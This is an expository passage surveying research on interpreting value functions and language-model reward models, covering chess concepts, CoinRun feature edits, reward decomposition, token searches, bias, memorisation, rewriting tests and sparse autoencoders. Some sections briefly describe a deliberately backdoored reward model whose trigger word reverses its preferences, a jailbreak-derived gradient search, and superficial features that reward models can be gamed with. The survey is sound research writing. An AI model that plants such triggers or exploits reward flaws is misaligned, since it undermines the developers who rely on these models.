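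A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Material is an extreme case, since anyone can calculate it by counting the pieces in the input. The fitted sum comes closer to reading the value function, but it misses anything AlphaZero has learned that isn't in Stockfish's list.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for that missing part by searching for directions in the network's activity that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from worse alternatives. They discarded directions that also explained human games well and kept those that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves. They then used each remaining direction to select a set of chess positions.

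Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally worked on new positions from the same sets. All four did better on the final positions than on the first. This suggests that people can learn from a value function's concepts even when nobody has named them. But with four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The grandmasters also learned which moves to play in certain positions, which falls short of being able to predict the evaluation.

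### Reading and editing a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, examines an agent in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and touching a hazard just ends the level.

A single network processed the image for both the policy and the value function. The researchers grouped the parts of the network that tended to be active together, and looked at the images that activated each group most. Several groups corresponded to recognisable things, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Attribution then split the value estimate for a given frame among these groups and the places on the screen where they were active. A person could watch a recording, see the estimate drop and find that most of the drop came from a buzzsaw ahead.

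Unlike the heat maps for Michaud and colleagues' reward networks, these displays showed which kind of object mattered and whether it raised or lowered the value. They still provided only a hypothesis about how the network worked, which Hilton and colleagues tested by editing the weights. They removed the influence of the buzzsaw feature and predicted that the agent would behave as if it couldn't see buzzsaws. The edited agent ran into buzzsaws far more often, while its other kinds of failure changed much less. Editing the feature for left-moving enemies had a similar effect for those enemies.

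This is strong evidence about the features but limited evidence about the value function. The policy shares the edited layers, so the edit that changed the agent's behaviour affected both. The method also needs features that people can recognise. When the researchers trained agents on fewer levels, they could interpret fewer features. They suggest that readable features appear only when the training environments vary enough, because otherwise an agent can memorise details of particular levels.

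### Keeping rewards apart

Attribution divides a value according to what the network sees. It is also possible to divide it according to which rewards the agent expects. If a reward is a sum of named parts, a system can learn a separate forecast for each part. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) used this method, called reward decomposition, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The forecasts are for actions, so that Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s:

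$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest total, and each part must be a forecast of what happens if it keeps choosing this way. If the fuel forecast were instead based on an agent that always saves fuel, and the landing forecast on one that always lands carefully, the sum would mix two different futures and would not accurately describe either.

Suppose a spacecraft that is trying to land can fire its engine or drift, with these made-up forecasts:

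| Part of the reward | Fire | Drift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 60 | 52 | +8 |
| Crashing | −10 | −25 | +15 |
| Fuel | −12 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | 38 | 21 | +17 |

Firing increases the fuel penalty by 6, but the lower crash penalty alone outweighs this. Juozapaitis and colleagues present the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which here contains only "crashing". When there are many parts, this set is much shorter than the full table.

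The method adds little overhead, and the parts add up to the number the agent uses to choose its action, so the explanation comes from the decision itself rather than from a guess made afterwards. However, the reward must divide into meaningful parts. Each forecast is also learned, so it may be wrong, and it combines how bad something is with how likely it is. A crash forecast of −10 could mean a 10% chance of losing 100 points or a certain loss of 10. Researchers have also tested with human subjects whether such tables help people understand an agent.

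### Value signals in language models

A language model can also forecast its own success. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, obtained two probabilities from language models. For the first, they prompted a model with a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. For the second, they trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They had the model answer each question 30 times and used the fraction of correct answers as the training target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of about 67%.

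The first probability is a judgement of an answer, like a reward. The second is a value in the sense used here, because it predicts how well a particular model will do from a given starting point. It rose, as it should, when the researchers added a relevant document or a hint to the prompt, which made the model more likely to succeed. The forecasts partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but the percentages were less reliable there.

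Reinforcement learning for language models has often used a separate value network to estimate, partway through an answer, how well the finished answer will score. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such networks on mathematical problems. The researchers had the model finish the solution many times from each of the intermediate steps they examined, and used the average result as the true value. The networks' estimates were often poor, and they ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

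Decoding one of these networks would mostly reveal its mistakes, so it makes sense to test a value function's predictions before trying to interpret it. Many developers now avoid the problem by training without a value network. They sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's score with the group's average, which leaves no value function to inspect.

### Liking a situation or expecting to do well from it

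In CoinRun, a buzzsaw ahead lowers the agent's value estimate because it could keep the agent from reaching the coin. The estimate could be the same for an agent that lost points for touching buzzsaws, and so could the share of it that attribution assigns to the buzzsaw. Neither measurement alone shows whether an agent avoids buzzsaws only to reach the coin or would avoid them even if they did no other harm.

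If the value function is exact, the Bellman equation offers a way to tell them apart. Subtracting the discounted value of the next situation from the current value leaves the reward for the step:

$$r = V(x) - \gamma V(x')$$

On the A-B-C map, this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for the step from A to B, and 1 for entering C. So A has a high value only because of where it leads. The calculation requires knowing which action the agent would take and what would happen next. If chance affects the next situation, V(x′) has to be an average.

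It also turns any error in the values into an error in the reward. For the one-link pendulum, even the value-iteration formulas that best satisfied the Bellman equation had a typical error of about 0.6. An error that large would make many of the recovered rewards useless, because the true rewards lay between 0 and about −3.1. The value networks in *VinePPO* would presumably do worse.

The other option is to change the environment so that buzzsaws are harmless, then continue training. The first agent's value estimates near buzzsaws should rise, while the second agent's should stay lower because it still loses points for touching them. The test requires further training because both networks would otherwise keep assigning low values to images of buzzsaws.

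## What do the reward models used for language models reward?

Anyone who can run a language reward model can use it to score an answer to a prompt, without knowing anything about the network's internals. The hard part is choosing which answers to score, because nobody can score every possible text.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) made the problem manageable by asking for a single word. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, emoji, bits of code and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This gave about 256,000 answers for reward models built on Google's language model Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The study covered ten open reward models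 with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of which were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, in January 2025. The scores within one model can be compared because every token answers the same prompt, but scores from different prompts could not be.

### The greatest thing ever

Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, who built one on Gemma and the other on Llama.

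| | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
| Among the lowest scores | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

"Sonder" means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Christian and colleagues attribute the bottom of the Gemma list to training against harmful answers, and the bottom of the Llama list to training for helpful ones.

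Both models gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The Llama-based one scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06. The researchers think such words probably appear mostly in the rejected answers in the training data, which would teach the reward model to give the words themselves low scores. They could not trace the low scores to particular data because developers had documented the training poorly.

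Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held for all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, for eight with "greatest" and for seven with "worst". Positive words are more frequent in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for how positive each word was. The effect was then significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". A language model learns which words are common during its original training, and Christian and colleagues suspect that some of this carries over into the reward.

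Switching from "best" to "worst" also showed how a question's framing affects the scores. Negative words now scored higher, as they should, but the ranking did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Most models also separated positive words from one another more sharply when asked for the best thing, and half of them separated negative words more sharply when asked for the worst. People show a similar pattern when choosing which of two holidays to take or which to cancel. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators only which answer is better produces reward models that barely distinguish bad answers from terrible ones.

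### Comparison with human rankings

The researchers compared the reward models' scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices by 12,515 people. The reward models scored these items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

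The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between people and reward models averaged 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. Reward models agreed less with people on the 100 items people ranked lowest (tau of 0.08) than on the 100 they ranked highest (0.19), which fits the worry about bad answers.

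| Item | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Five reward models put "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra", and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Some of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because the website's users are volunteers, see pictures, and answer a slightly different question. It would also be odd for an assistant to name any ethnic group as the greatest thing ever, so a low score for "Black people" is weaker evidence of bias than the table suggests. A search over longer strings provides better evidence. In that search, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A low score is appropriate for the "worst" question, but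 low scores on both suggest that the reward model penalises the mention, whatever the answer says about the group.

### From one word to longer answers

That search used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers invented to find text that gets past a language model's safety training. It starts from a string, such as a row of x's, and uses the gradient to propose token swaps. Christian and colleagues adapted it to search for text with the highest or lowest reward, and ran it on the small Gemma-based model.

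The results were often ungrammatical. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" combined "authentic Love" with "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. Strings that called the question subjective scored well for both "best" and "worst", while strings of code scored badly for both. These patterns match the single-token results. Christian and colleagues regard the search as a proof of concept, and they did not formally test longer answers for the framing effect or for the match with human rankings.

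One result suggests caution in generalising from single words to sentences. The best single token for "greatest thing ever" scored about 4.6, while the best three-token answer, "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it, scored 9.4. "LIFE" alone can't have scored above 4.6, so the punctuation added almost 5 points, more than the difference between most of the words near the top of the list. The ranking of single words shows which words a reward model favours when nothing else differs, but real answers differ in many other ways.

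### Where "Freedom" and "Love" come from

Christian and a partly different group then investigated why the Gemma-based and Llama-based models ranked such different tokens highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of base model, the language model from which developers build the reward model, accounts for about 27% of the variance in how the ten reward models' token rankings differ. This figure alone doesn't show that the base model causes the differences. In the original analysis, most of the base model's influence disappeared once the researchers also took leaderboard position into account. But the three highest-placed models were all Gemma-based and the next six all Llama-based, so those data could hardly separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard position.

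The follow-up measured the difference more carefully, with 54 versions of the prompt and a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed with "worst thing" prompts. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

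The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words as answers, both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues then expressed the difference between two base models as a reward. As the robot-drawer example showed, ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. The calculation also works backwards. For any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can ask which reward would turn the first into the second:

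$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. The ratio is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.6. Suppose also that a fragment of code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama. Both models would almost never produce it, but the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9, so the fragment would rank far above "Freedom". The researchers therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 and the fragment a score near zero. To check the weighted measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to use ten words associated with authority more often. The measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

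The implicit reward for a hypothetical step from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model was highest for the token "Freedom". The second-highest token was "That", so the measure also reflects how the models tend to begin a sentence. The lowest was a formatting mark, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size. The implicit reward describes how the two models in a pair differ before any preference data is introduced.

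To see how long the difference lasts, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one for words like "families", but the gap did not close. In runs on another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That was not enough for a third base model, Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma.

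Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may also preserve its leanings. These runs are much stronger evidence than the 27% figure because only the base model differed, but they still concern one-word answers. Christian and colleagues infer from the top-scoring tokens that the leaning will reach language models trained on these rewards, but they did not train any to test this.

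### Whose opinions score highest

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. A softmax, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, turned the scores into percentages. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then measured how close these percentages were to the responses of 60 groups of people, defined by traits such as age, income and religion.

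How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, scores for how closely the models matched all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The models differed less in which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of income groups was almost the same across models (0.91), but there was almost no consistency in whether the models matched citizens or non-citizens better (0.05).

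The percentages depend on the scale of the scores as well as their order. If a reward model gave the same three answers scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the percentages would be 51%, 31% and 19%. A reward model whose scores differ little could therefore appear to match a divided public closely without having learned anyone's opinions, and groups whose members disagree among themselves could appear well represented. This may explain some of the differences Elle found.

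Tests with stereotypes avoid that problem because they use only the highest-scoring answer. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell without more information. One reward model, Beaver, never scored such an answer highest, while another usually did. Elle also tested whether putting a description of a person before the question, such as their sex, would move the scores towards the views of that person's group. The scores barely moved, and most models matched the groups better without the description. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

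### What reward models memorise

Token searches and survey questions both use answers much shorter than those that reward models usually score. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used whole conversations from two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of each dataset, so that every pair of answers was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the model gave to the human choice with and without the pair in its training data. If the average is 90% with the pair and 40% without it, the 50-point difference measures how much the model memorised that pair.

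The researchers then described each pair by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether the answer complied with the request, along with what the datasets recorded about the users and models. A second network learned to predict memorisation from these. In PRISM, where answers came from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each answer. The reward models were not given this information but inferred it from the writing style. They had learned to favour the output of certain models, and memorised the cases in which people had preferred the other answer.

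In Community, the user's education was an important predictor. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised something about how the dataset was put together, rather than learned a difference in taste between social groups. They found that almost all of the less-educated users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and they found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topic.

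On new pairs, the reward models relied too much on simple cues, giving higher scores to longer answers and to answers that complied with the request. They learned most exceptions only by memorising them. In PRISM, the heavily memorised pairs tended to have a very short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. These reward models therefore seem to generalise poorly to one-word answers, which is another reason for caution about the token search.

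Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these associations do not establish cause. The descriptions explained only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation, and five runs without a given pair leave a lot of noise. Longer answers may also differ from shorter ones in accuracy or detail. Testing whether length itself raises the score requires changing an answer's length and nothing else.

### Changing one thing in an answer

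This approach, called counterfactual rewriting, alters text much as the earlier grid and robot experiments altered their inputs. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it rarely changes just one thing. When asked to lengthen an answer, it may also correct a spelling mistake or smooth the style.

*RATE* (2024) corrects for this with a second rewrite. Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 and the language model's longer version scores 3.0. The simple estimate of the effect of length is 1.0. The language model then shortens the longer version, and the result scores 2.6. Both rewritten versions should have the polish that the language model adds, so the better estimate is 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. The correction works as long as the language model makes the same unintended changes when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.

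Such a test still needs someone to suggest length in the first place. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to make the suggestions. It receives a prompt and two answers, is told which scored higher, and lists possible reasons, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". The training had two stages:

1. The explainer learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.
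2. It proposed several reasons for each new pair, and another language model tested them by rewriting. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one. The explainer then learned to produce reasons like those that passed both tests and to avoid those that failed.

For one reward model, FsfairX, the second stage raised the share of the best explainer's reasons that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o reached 36%, and an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes reached 21%. Any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass, so if rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of reasons would pass both tests.

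Another prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer works through the problem in steps and arrives at 24, while the other just states 4. The reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4, though both are wrong. Removing the steps from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6, so this reward model appears to reward answers that look worked out, even when the working is wrong.

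### Does a rewrite change only what it should?

He and colleagues tried to keep the rewrites small. Before rewriting, a language model checks that the feature distinguishes the two answers and marks the phrases that show it, and the rewriter focuses on those phrases. Two language models then rated the quality of rewrites for 50 pairs from 1 to 10, and the averages were all above 9. One of the raters had also done the rewriting, and people did not check the ratings in this test.

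The printed examples are less reassuring. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason for the better answer's higher score is that it responds directly before adding context. The lower-scoring answer is confused and claims at one point that cattle have wings or the ability to fly. When the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of it, the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But this also gave a muddled answer a clear and correct statement, so the rise can't be credited to directness alone. The opposite rewrite was cleaner because it moved the good answer's conclusion after the explanation and kept nearly all the content. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. Requiring both tests to succeed therefore offers some protection, but the size of the change in either one may be misleading.

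### Six ways to look better

He and colleagues then used the explainer to look for flaws in a reward model built on Mistral 7B. From 50 pairs of answers, they kept only the reasons that passed both rewriting tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 sorted these reasons into six groups. To illustrate the groups, the researchers altered the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" in six ways.

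| What the reward model favours | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Says the same thing again in a second sentence |
| Polished style | "May anticipate" replaces "can expect" |
| Repeating the user's context | Opens with the earlier 68% figure from the question |
| Broader scope | Adds a remark about other measures of performance |
| Assertive wording | "Should expect" replaces "can expect" |
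| Precise uncertainty | Adds a confidence of 80–90% |

These features are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and a developer can act on them. However, the list is based on few cases, only those of the 50 pairs on which the reward model and people disagreed. Some of the features can also be useful in an answer, such as a range of uncertainty when there is a basis for it.

The researchers used the lists to repair three reward models. They took answers that people had rejected and inserted one of the features without improving the answers. Further training on pairs of a preferred answer and an altered rejected one should teach the reward model to prefer the better answer even when the worse one has the feature. For comparison, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives the scores on two tests of resistance to superficial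 features.

| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-based, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Mistral-based, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

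Targeted data gave the best result in every row. On RewardHackBench, though, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the improvement for each reward model. The case for the discovered features is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where most of the gain for FsfairX and the Mistral-based model came only with the targeted data. Skywork, which started with the highest scores, hardly changed on either test. On a third test, which measures general ability to judge answers, FsfairX gained 1.7 points, the Mistral-based model lost 1.3 and Skywork lost 0.4.

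## What can be found inside a language reward model?

Rewriting an answer to see how the reward model's score changes works only if someone first suggests what to change. Looking inside the network might reveal things that nobody would have thought to test.

A reward model seems easier to interpret than a language model that writes text, because it outputs a single number rather than one for every token in its vocabulary. Nadaf (2026) also points out in *reward-lens* that preference data come in pairs, so there is always a natural comparison to make, and that a reward model's last step is a weighted sum with fixed weights.

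### One weighted sum

The last step of the calculation is

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here h is the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. In the models Nadaf examined, which have 8 billion parameters, h is a list of 4,096 numbers. The reward direction w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant.

The state h is itself a sum. These networks pass a running total from layer to layer, and each layer has two components that read the total and add something to it. The attention component brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network of its own, processes the state at one token. If e is the starting state and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the two components of layer ℓ add, then

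$$h = e + \sum_{\ell} \left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right)$$

Putting this into the formula for the score gives

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell} \left(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\right) + b$$

A reward model with 32 layers therefore has 64 contributions, which add up to the score when combined with the starting term and the constant. Before the weighted sum, the network rescales the final state to a standard size, and Nadaf treats this step as part of w. The scale is a known number for any one answer, so the split can still be exact. But changing one contribution also changes the scale, which changes the effect of all the others.

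Nadaf also applied w to the running total after each layer, to see where the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer appears. In Skywork, a widely used open reward model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. Nadaf interprets this as a sign that the preference forms near the output. But earlier layers may already compute which answer is better and store the result in a direction that w doesn't measure.

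### From layers to learned features

The split by layers passes the calculation test but not the meaning test. We can calculate that the last MLP contributed 5.6, but we can't tell from that number what the MLP responded to, because each component handles many things at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's state as a combination of a few directions from a large collection:

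$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + c$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a learned feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is in the text at hand. The constant c is the same for every text. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce h accurately while keeping almost all the $f_i$ at zero. To find out what a feature stands for, people or a language model read the texts in which it is most active. The score then becomes

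$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot c + b$$

Each unit of activity in feature i changes the score by $w \cdot d_i$, which can be computed without running the reward model on any text.

As an invented example, suppose the state has only two numbers, with w = (3, −1), b = 0.5 and c = 0. The feature "gives a reason" has the direction (1, 0) and "repeats itself" has the direction (0, 1), so their weights in the score are 3 and −1.

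| | Gives a reason | Repeats itself | Score from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P | 1 | 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 |
| Answer Q | 1 | 2 | 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Both answers give a reason, and Q scores lower because it repeats itself more. The split is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the state perfectly. If P's real state is (1.1, 0.4), its real score is 3.4, and the features leave 0.4 of it unexplained.

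A list like this with thousands of features instead of two would be close to a readable formula for the reward. Nadaf proposes this experiment but has not run it. The formula applies fully only to the final state. If the autoencoder is applied to an earlier layer, $w \cdot d_i$ does not capture what later layers do to the features. The experiments below all used earlier layers, so the researchers had to find the relevant features in other ways.

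### Polite phrases and web addresses

In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using about 32,000 features per layer. They used gradients to estimate which features affected the score most, then removed the top 300 one at a time and measured the actual change in score.

Some features lowered the score when an answer said "I don't know", repeated earlier text or contained a web address. Others raised it when the answer included thanks or a polite reply, or when the assistant admitted a mistake and agreed with the user. The researchers used these features to write answers that scored higher than a plain correct one, even though they were no more helpful or were worse. Removing the features reduced this advantage but often didn't eliminate it, so something else in the network also contributed.

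Several readers thought the features looked superficial. A web address can be what the user needs, and hardly anyone would say they prefer responses without links. The researchers replied that this was a weak reward model trained on inconsistent data, and that they expected better ones to be less crude. They had also looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps. Many of the other features they saw, such as staying on topic, seemed sensible.

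Another objection was that developers already find such flaws without an autoencoder, by reading high-scoring answers and testing their guesses. The researchers had not compared the two methods, but they suggested that one advantage of the autoencoder is that its features can reveal side effects of a rewrite, such as a deleted full stop.

### Safety features as a filter for training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked specifically for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features three quarters of the way through each network. To rank the features, they compared each one's total activity in the chosen answers, $h^+$, with its total in the rejected ones, $h^-$:

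$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

C is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 600 and 200 scores 400/900, or 0.44, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top features related to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest rating. GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating to more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features.

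GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's score was +0.59, so it was more active in the chosen answers, which are supposed to be the safe ones. Perhaps safe answers name the harm when they refuse, and the feature responds to the topic regardless of the answer's attitude towards it. A reader who relied on the description alone could easily conclude that the reward model gives high reward to harmful content.

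To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to score every training pair for how strongly it taught safety. They then swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, so that the unsafe answer counted as the better one, and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's results on the safety and chat parts of the RewardBench test after 5% of the labels were swapped.

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety | Chat |
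|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features picked out pairs that mattered almost only for safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores also raised the safety result slightly, from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing more did not help further, probably because it also discards useful borderline cases.

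This is good evidence that the features respond to safety-related text, but weaker evidence about how the reward model computes its scores. The ranking formula uses only how active a feature is, not its effect on the score. A separate classifier for safe and unsafe text might have selected much the same pairs.

### Features behind contradictory choices

A reward model may prefer the right answer and then change its mind when someone rewords both answers without changing what they say. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features behind such reversals. Its experiments started from pairs that four reward models ranked correctly and altered them in three ways until the order flipped:

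- GPT-4o paraphrased the words to which the score was most sensitive.
- The better answer got an added warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one got a remark that it was helpful and safe.
- The prompt got a trigger word. This applied only to a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on corrupted data, so that the word would reverse its preferences.

The added remarks are slightly less harmless than the other changes, because a person might also think less of an answer that contains a warning against relying on it.

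A small classifier then learned to tell altered pairs from original ones. Its input was the difference between the two answers in each pair, measured either in the network's raw activity at layer 12 or in the features of a sparse autoencoder. The figures below are for a set of harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and ranges cover the different reward models.

| Alteration | Classifier accuracy, raw activity | Classifier accuracy, learned features |
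|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 51–56% | 92–95% |
| Added remark | 69–79% | 94–98% |
| Trigger word | 54% | 93% |

The classifier did little better than guessing for paraphrases when it used raw activity. The autoencoder computes its features from the same activity, so it can't add information. But it processes each token separately before the results are averaged over the answer, so a feature that is very active on a few words may remain detectable when averaging the raw activity would have obscured it.

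The high accuracy doesn't show that these features cause the reversals. The comparison was with the original pairs rather than with paraphrases that kept the order, so a classifier could do well by recognising GPT-4o's style.

Repairing the scores is a better test. One method suppresses the features that the alterations activate most. Another learns a correction to the score from all the features. The table shows how many flipped pairs each method put back in the right order.

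| Alteration | Suppressing features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 26–44% | 21–65% |
| Added remark | 25–61% | 81–100% |
| Trigger word | 95% | 21% |

The trigger word seems to act through a few features that can be switched off. Paraphrases were much harder to correct. Every pair in this test started in the wrong order, so choosing the order at random would fix half of them, and most of the paraphrase results fall below that. However, random choice would also reverse half of the pairs that started in the right order, while the learned correction preserved 85% to 98% of those. On a second dataset, about truthful answers, the learned correction did better and fixed 52% to 82% of the paraphrases.

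Suppressing the paraphrase features can also make a reward model less accurate in general. In one of the four models, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, from 83.0% to 59.6%, so the features were evidently useful for more than paraphrases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* calls them unstable, but what makes them unreliable under paraphrase may be hard to separate from what makes them useful.

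### Contributions and causes

Unlike removing a feature or swapping a component's activity, splitting the score into contributions is not a causal test, because it only divides up a score the network has already computed. Nadaf checked whether the two kinds of method give consistent results for Skywork and for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 separate scores.

For the causal test, called patching, Nadaf ran the network on the preferred answer, replaced one component's activity with its activity on the rejected answer, and recorded how much the score changed. Nadaf repeated this for all 64 components and compared their ranking by patching effect with their ranking by contribution, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

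| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Contributions did not predict patching effects in either model. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them changed almost nothing. The largest patching effects came from the first two layers.

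Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy. As another invented example, suppose layer 10 lowers the score by 2 when an answer is rude, and layer 20 also detects rudeness but lowers the score by 2 only if no earlier layer has done so. Layer 10's contribution is −2, but its patching effect is 0, because layer 20 lowers the score instead when layer 10 is disabled. The opposite can happen in the first layers, which recognise words. They may add almost nothing along w directly but have a large patching effect, because everything later depends on them.

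Redundancy can't fully explain this, because only the final rescaling and the weighted sum come after the last MLP, so no other component can compensate for it. A simpler possible explanation is that the last MLP adds about the same amount to both answers' scores. Its contribution could then be large even though swapping one answer's activity for the other's would make little difference.

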